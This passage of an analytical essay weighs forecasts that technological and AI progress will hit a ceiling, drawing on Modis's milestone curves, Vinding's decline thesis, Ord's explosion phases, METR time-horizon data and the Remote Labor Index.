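Modis makes a separate argument from the timing of great events. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) gathered lists of turning points from thirteen sources, covering the Big Bang to the Internet. The 302 events formed 28 clusters, and he took the average date of each cluster as a milestone.

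He then assumed that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and that all 28 are equally important. The change that a milestone brings is therefore inversely proportional to the gap that follows it:

change = importance/gap.

Modis dates modern physics and electricity to 1900; nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to 1950; and the Internet to 1995. The gaps are 50 and 45 years, so by his measure the 1950 milestone produced roughly 11% more change than the 1900 one. He uses the same measure for complexity.

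He plotted these values against milestone number, not date, and fitted two curves. One was exponential, and the other was a logistic curve's slope, which rises to a peak and then falls. He used each curve to calculate when the next milestones would come.

| Milestone after the Internet | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
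| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential forecast has failed. In an update with the same title, published in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) noted that milestones due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 hadn't appeared, and took this as confirmation that there will be no singularity.

But that forecast was much more extreme than ordinary exponential growth. It was exponential in the number of milestones, so each gap between milestones was less than half as long as the one before. Because the gaps add up to a finite time, infinitely many milestones would have had to arrive by the early 2020s, which is a finite-time singularity in calendar time. The forecast's failure is evidence against the view that change would become infinite by then, which Kurzweil did not hold.

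A milestone in 2033 would not have confirmed the slowdown either, because it would have come only 38 years after the Internet, and the previous gap was 45 years. If milestones kept arriving every 45 years, the next would come in 2040, and the method is too rough to distinguish 2033 from 2040. The logistic forecast's following gap, from 2033 to 2078, is 45 years again. The forecast has no gap longer than that until after 2078, so the decline could not be properly tested until the twenty-second century.

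The data are also weak. Modis acknowledges that one source was a professor's assignment for a biology class, that another was his own guesses, and that he had to supply the dates for a third. The two curves fit about equally well except at the last point, the 45-year gap between 1950 and 1995. Working back from the exponential forecast gives a gap of about 29 years, which would put the last milestone around 1979. The microprocessor and the personal computer both date from the 1970s. If Modis's sources had treated them as the milestone instead of the Internet, the last point would have been close to the exponential.

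People also remember recent events better than old ones. Modis raised this problem himself in 2012, after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and belonged on the list of milestones. He wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years, and conceded that fading memory could by itself explain why milestones seem to cluster near the present. If it does, there may have been no acceleration for either curve to describe.

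Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, answers that people don't forget the most important events, and that the forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance. People are indeed unlikely to forget something as important as the steam engine within five centuries. But relying on so few milestones makes the forecast fragile, because the curve has three adjustable numbers and each date is an average of events that may be decades apart.

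It is also doubtful that a single curve should cover both the formation of galaxies and the invention of writing. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) distinguishes two patterns of complexity growth and finds that in the universe at large, growth slowed over billions of years. Modis's newer studies use only human milestones, starting with the control of fire. He reports that leaving out the earlier milestones hardly changes the fit because their values are so small.

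### Whether complexity has to fall

In later work, Modis (2024) offers a physical reason for the decline. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, first published in 2022, starts with the example of cream in a cup of coffee. Before anyone stirs, the cream lies on top and the cup is easy to describe. Once the two are fully mixed, the cup is easy to describe again because it is the same everywhere. In between, it contains swirls that would take a long description. Entropy, roughly the amount of disorder, rises the whole time, but complexity rises and then falls.

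Modis defines entropy as the information a system contains, and complexity as its capacity to take in more at a given time. He concludes that complexity C is the rate at which entropy S grows:

C = dS/dt.

If entropy follows an S-curve towards a maximum, complexity has to peak halfway and then decline. He believes human society is at that peak now.

The argument works, at best, for a closed system such as the cup, which nothing enters or leaves. Earth, however, absorbs sunlight and radiates the same amount of energy into space as infrared. It emits about twenty infrared photons for each photon of sunlight, and they carry entropy away. This lets living things and machines build up order for as long as the Sun shines. The same paper calls the world described by the milestones "a non-equilibrium open system", so the entropy argument doesn't show that its complexity must fall.

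Even in a closed system, the equation implies that anything in equilibrium has no complexity, because dS/dt is zero when nothing is changing. In 2025 Modis accepted that this is wrong and that the equation "cannot be rigorously generalized", but he thinks it still holds roughly.

The timescale is wrong too. Modis supports his peak in complexity by noting that the Sun is about halfway through its life, and his curve implies that the universe will last roughly another 15 billion years. A 1% error in that figure is 150 million years. Even if complexity must peak near the middle of such a span, we can't infer from that whether technological change will slow this century.

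Population growth gives Modis a more plausible mechanism. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) finds that the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, about 23 to 25 years before the peak of his complexity curve. That is roughly how long a newborn takes to grow up and contribute something new. This resembles Kremer's idea that more people produce more inventions. However, the peaks of any two single-peaked curves will line up if you can choose the delay, and Modis himself says the match isn't proof. If AI systems come to do much of the inventing, the number of young adults will matter less.

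### Whether AI arrived ten years early

In his 2022 paper, Modis found no milestone since the Internet. He suggested that the milestone due in 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars. In 2025, he decided that AI had become a milestone in 2023, "ten years earlier" than he had expected.

A list that includes the Internet but leaves out AI would be hard to justify. ANSI's *What Is the AI Singularity?* reports that 88% of organisations use AI in at least one part of their business. AI systems have also settled questions in computer science that had been open for decades. Modis argues that people recognised the importance of AI at once, as they had with the Internet.

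The date is less certain. Someone looking back from 2100 might choose 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, or some later year when AI took over most research. Modis dates a milestone by averaging the dates of the events in its cluster, so if robots and new medicines follow in the 2030s, the average could still come out near 2033. His original forecast hasn't failed, but it is hard to prove wrong because it allows for an error of ten years or more.

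With AI on the list, Modis expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052, followed by others at increasingly long intervals. He thinks AI's arrival reinforces his conclusion that complexity is at its peak. But an early milestone means a shorter gap, and by his own formula a shorter gap means more change. By the dates he gives in 2026, the gaps between milestones since the Renaissance are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. None is longer than the one before it, so the decline appears only in the projected part of the curve.

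The same numbers could support the opposite forecast. The last gap between milestones was about 60% as long as the one before it. If every later gap shrank in that proportion, the next milestone would come around 2040, and infinitely many would arrive by about 2067. This forecast is no more reliable than Modis's, because it depends on a single ratio. Nobody using his method can calculate how much change AI has brought until the next milestone arrives.

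## What bounded growth predicts, and how to test it

The claim that growth is bounded predicts almost nothing about the next few decades unless it also specifies how high the ceiling is and what path growth takes towards it. People who think growth must end disagree about both. Modis expects a ceiling within about a factor of ten and thinks the slowdown has begun. The writer Magnus Vinding expects growth rates to keep drifting down. Ord describes an explosion that ends at a ceiling far above today's level. In *The Limits to Growth*, output peaks and then falls.

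| Forecast | What growth should look like | When it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Near ceiling | Percentage growth is already falling, with at most a tenfold rise to come | Now |
| Decline towards zero | World growth stays below its 1960s peak and keeps falling | Gradually, over decades to centuries |
| Distant ceiling after an explosion | Growth speeds up sharply, stays fast, and slows only near the end | After AI takes over most AI research |
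| Overshoot and decline | Output peaks, then falls for decades | By about 2040 |
| Continued exponential growth | Percentage growth stays the same | Always |

Different forecasts can be right about different quantities. AI systems could improve explosively at programming while world output grew more slowly every decade.

### Vinding's decline towards zero

In *The future of growth*, Vinding concludes from Hanson's calculation about atoms and from the limits on energy and computing that present growth rates can last a few thousand years at most. A civilisation might last a trillion years, so its fastest growth must happen close to our own time.

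The growth rate may already have peaked. World output grew by about 6% in 1965 and about 3% in 2022, although it had doubled three times in between. Vinding finds no earlier case in which output doubled three times and growth then slowed.

Slower population growth (down from 2.3% a year to 0.84%) accounts for about half of that fall, and AI systems that do research could make up for the missing people. The rest comes from slower growth in output per person, which population can't explain as directly.

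A falling growth rate also doesn't have to lead to a ceiling. Here are three simple rules that all fit 6% in 1965 and 3% in 2022:

| Rule for the growth rate | 2040 | 2100 | Ceiling, as a multiple of 2022 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by the same number of points each year | 2.1% | 0% | 2.4 |
| Halves every 57 years | 2.4% | 1.2% | 12 |
| Falls in inverse proportion to the years since 1908 | 2.6% | 1.8% | none |

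Under the third rule, the growth rate approaches zero, but output eventually passes every finite level. The three forecasts for 2040 differ by only half a percentage point, and world growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next.

Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* adds evidence from hardware. The combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers grew exponentially until about 2013 and then fell behind the trend. Their combined speed later dropped below what the old trend had projected for the single fastest machine. Vinding also cites the software engineer Ramez Naam, who pointed out in 2010 that Intel had long used its own chips to design better chips, a feedback loop that never led to runaway growth.

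The Intel example is weaker than it looks, because people still did much of the work. In the growth models described earlier, feedback can stay modest while machines do part of the research and become explosive once they do nearly all of it. Vinding replies that software engineers are not the only bottleneck, because a million times as many would soon be waiting for chips and electricity.

Vinding doesn't rule out an explosion. Hanson has suggested that the world economy could enter a new period in which it doubles every week or two. Vinding says growth would then reach its limits within a century or two. Estimates of the physical limits might also be too high or too low. Vinding's forecast that growth rates will eventually be close to zero is therefore firm, but the forecast for this century is a judgement that could change.

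### Six places to stop

An explosion could stop at several different heights. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

1. Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, and couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead.
2. Resources. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and the others are a long way off.
3. Hardware. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
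4. Algorithms. The best possible neural network may likewise be far from the best use of a given amount of computing.
5. Data. Little training data exists for skills that people can't put into words, or that depend on local circumstances.
6. Earlier stalls. The AI system that starts the process may have flaws that stop it before any other limit matters.

The lowest of these ceilings stops growth, so two explosions that began with different systems could end at very different levels. Some of the ceilings can also rise. If silicon chips reached their limit and engineers then found something better, growth would level off and start again, as US oil production did. A plateau in AI would therefore be good evidence of a ceiling on the methods of the time, but weak evidence of a ceiling on intelligence.

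Forethought's estimate of roughly 100 doublings combines limits on resources, hardware and algorithms. It doesn't account for a shortage of data or an early stall.

### An explosion with a ceiling

Ord thinks a plausible explosion would go through four phases. At first human researchers set the pace and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement takes less time, so the growth rate climbs. Eventually the rounds can't get any shorter. If each one still improves the system by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase. Finally capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

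Suppose capability doubles in every round and the ceiling is 100 doublings away. The first round takes a year, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, until rounds level off at a month each. The first 11 doublings take about four and a half years, and the other 89, at a month each, take about seven and a half. Reaching the ceiling therefore takes about 12 years.

Someone extrapolating the original pace would have expected 12 doublings in that time, a rise of about 4,000-fold. The actual rise would be about 10³⁰-fold. Earlier trends would have been useless for prediction, which is all that the definition of a technological singularity requires. The ceiling existed from the beginning, but nobody would have noticed it during the first eleven years. Capability would take less than five months to grow from a quarter of the ceiling to 90% of it.

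The example depends on every round giving the same percentage gain. Ord notes that if each round adds a fixed amount instead, growth becomes linear once the rounds stop getting shorter. But AI could cause an upheaval without changing the shape of the curve. If it simply made research ten times faster, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

### Looking for a ceiling in the data

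The logistic formula provides a test for a ceiling. If you plot the percentage growth rate g against the level X, you get a straight line,

g = a(1 − X/M),

which begins at the initial rate a and reaches zero at the ceiling M. Exponential growth gives a flat line, and hyperbolic growth gives a rising one.

If the growth rate falls in a straight line as the quantity grows, you can estimate the ceiling long before growth stops. For example, if growth starts at 40% a year when the quantity is near zero and has slowed to 30% when it reaches 500, the rate has fallen by a quarter, so 500 is a quarter of the ceiling, which is 2,000.

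Errors in the data can easily hide the slope. If a quantity began by growing at a continuous rate of 40% a year and stands at 100 today, its growth should have slowed to 38% with a ceiling of 2,000, but should still be 40% with a ceiling of 100 million.

If each measurement has an error of about 10%, a growth rate calculated from two of them is off by about 14 percentage points, so a difference of 2 points can't be detected. Even twelve yearly measurements, covering the rise from about 1 to 100, help little, because the best-fitting exponential typically differs from the logistic curve by less than 1%. Telling the two ceilings apart with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) would take about 60 measurements a year with 10% errors, or one a year with 1.3% errors.

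If you kept measuring once a year, the lower ceiling would become detectable nearly five years later, when the quantity had risen another fivefold to about 500.

The second problem, which better data can't solve, is that not every curve with a ceiling is logistic. On a Gompertz curve, which biologists use for the growth of tumours, the growth rate falls by the same amount with each doubling. Suppose such a curve starts at 1, with an initial growth rate of 40% and a ceiling of one million. When it reaches 100, growth has slowed to 27%. Anyone who assumed a logistic curve would put the ceiling at about 300, too low by a factor of more than 3,000.

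### Curves fitted to AI's time horizon

The best-known record of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, since the AI system usually works several times faster than a person. Unlike a percentage score, the time horizon has no built-in maximum.

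From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled every 196 days, or grew 3.6-fold a year, according to METR figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days (margin of error 107 to 161), or grown sevenfold a year.

AI may have moved from one exponential to a faster one, which would explain the change, or growth may be super-exponential, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. If it kept falling by 50 days a year, it would reach zero in early 2028. Two estimates are far too few to support that extrapolation, and METR found in March 2025 that an exponential fitted the record much better than a hyperbola.

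By contrast, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been quickly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a company's total computing power, it can grow only as fast as that total. This is a better kind of argument for a slowdown than one based on the shape of a curve, because it is based on a specific resource limit.

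In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued from METR's data that growth might be levelling off. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found an inflexion point on 6 June 2025. Their curve missed the data by about 5 minutes on average, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

This comparison favours the logistic curve for two reasons unrelated to AI. The curve has an extra adjustable number, and Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Errors in minutes come almost entirely from the latest models. A tenfold error in GPT-2's horizon, which was a few seconds, would add almost nothing to the total. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

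The paper doesn't present the curve as a firm forecast, but the curve implies a ceiling below five hours. The inflexion point is halfway to the ceiling, and GPT-5, which came out two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The paper is dated 9 February 2026. Later that month METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, all of which is above the ceiling.

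Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the horizon is the product of two logistic curves. One represents basic ability and has its inflexion point in November 2024. The other represents reasoning, which AI companies began to train for directly in 2024, and has its inflexion point in June 2026. The second curve takes over from the first, as in Kurzweil's series of S-curves. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is a new breakthrough.

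METR's time horizon trend hasn't flattened so far. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in November and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the same update and add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

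The table extends each curve from the 12 hours that METR estimated in February.

| Curve | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | 38 hours | 510 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 68 hours | 3,300 hours |
| Single logistic curve of Ge and colleagues | under 5 hours | under 5 hours |

The last figure in the second row is more than a year and a half of full-time work. Forecasters who expected growth to continue have also been too cautious. In January, Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this was much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

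### How good the time-horizon data are

In January METR (2026) increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or longer. METR warned in May that the set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The set therefore had too few hard tasks just when the curves began to diverge.

The times for people are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the right correction could be anything from nothing to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is thus more reliable than any single horizon. However, METR may have given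 the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the trend as well.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may have exaggerated progress in those years but can't explain why the horizon grew even faster in 2025.

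A more serious doubt is that the tasks may not resemble real work. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ord suggests that progress could level off in areas without automatic checks, because reinforcement learning needs them. But these results come from a single point in time, so to show levelling off, METR would have to repeat the tests on later models and find little improvement.

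Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the companies. His extrapolation gives the best AI systems a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate on 1 September, but the companies' figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

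The large gap in level doesn't by itself point to a ceiling, since a quantity can start low and grow quickly. The slow growth is more relevant, but it was measured over only four months. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, which could matter a great deal at an 80% success rate. If a quarter of the tasks of every length couldn't be done as described, no AI system would reach 80%, and measured horizons would stay at zero however capable the systems became.

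### A score that has to level off

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to real work. It measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%.

That is a 16-fold rise in 13 months, and it can't happen again, because the score can't go above 100%. To see how misleading the coming slowdown could be, look at the odds of success instead. They rose from 1 in 39 to about 7 in 10, an increase of 27-fold. Suppose the odds keep rising 27-fold over every such period:

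| Time | Odds of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.026 | 2.5% |
| November 2026 | 0.70 | 41.3% |
| One period later | 19 | 95% |
| Two periods later | 530 | 99.8% |

The score gains 39 points in the first period, 54 in the second and less than 5 in the third. The odds grow exponentially throughout, but the score follows a logistic curve, with an inflexion point at 50%, because the test caps it at 100%. A real score might level off below 100%, because some projects have unclear instructions and judges disagree about quality.

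These figures illustrate the problem and don't forecast the score. They also don't show that ability is growing exponentially, since odds are as arbitrary a measure as percentages. If the index levels off at 95%, we will only be able to find out whether AI is still improving by giving it harder projects. A plateau at 60%, on projects that people can do, would be much better evidence that AI had stopped improving.

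### Computing power and its cost

One of Vinding's reasons for doubting an explosion has already failed. Vinding wrote that growth in the computing used for the largest AI training runs did "not appear to have continued after 2018". This was reasonable at the time. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, only about twice OpenAI's own estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. But if GPT-6 took about 10²⁷, as its reported number of chips suggests, the largest runs have grown about 3,000-fold since GPT-3, or almost fourfold a year.

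This pace can't last indefinitely either. New AI computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, so the largest training runs are taking a growing share of it. Money is another constraint. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, a single model would cost about 1% of the world's annual output by 2035. Unless AI makes the world much richer first, spending growth will have to slow before then.

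AI progress could continue even if computing power grew more slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon, with a plausible range from 31% to 71%. If computing power stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the horizon would double every 285 days instead of every 131. The actual slowdown would probably be greater, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

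AI research by AI could work in the other direction. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic removed some of the evidence from the published version.

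The start of Ord's second phase would look like this, but so would a single improvement in working methods that left the pace at twice the old one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the result as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, and as moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block any gain from extra AI labour, though a shortage could still begin to matter later. Davidson adds that some of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for everyone.

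### What would count against each view

No observation could refute the claim that growth has a ceiling, because the ceiling could always be higher than anything yet seen. Claims about how high the ceiling is, and how growth approaches it, are easier to test.

If METR's time horizon has a nearby ceiling, it should be visible soon. Ten times the February 2026 horizon of 12 hours is 120 hours, which the faster trend would reach in April 2027 and the slower one in November 2027, though the wide margin of error on the 12 hours could move both dates by several months. If AI systems go well past 120 hours on tasks that METR can measure properly, there is no such ceiling. If they stop short of 120 hours while the tests still have plenty of harder tasks, Modis's kind of forecast will have its first good result in AI.

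Vinding's forecast for this century would be wrong if world output grew faster than the mid-1960s rate of 6% a year for a decade or so. A single boom year wouldn't refute it, and neither would fast growth in AI companies' revenue. Steady growth of 2–3% wouldn't confirm the forecast, since people who expect exponential growth to continue predict the same thing. Lasting growth below 2% would favour Vinding's forecast over theirs.

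A constant exponential rate of AI progress is already doubtful, because the time horizon has been doubling faster since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019. If progress is exponential at a constant rate from here on, the doubling time should stay near 131 days. If growth instead overshoots and declines, output should be falling by 2040.

The view that an explosion will come first has the least definite date, so it has to be tested by a condition instead. If AI systems did nearly all AI research for several years, with plenty of computing power, and progress got no faster, the feedback would be too weak for an explosion. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Growth would still be speeding up if those times kept falling. If they stopped falling while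 each new system improved on the last by the same percentage, growth would have reached its fastest rate, and the next thing to watch for would be smaller gains from each round.
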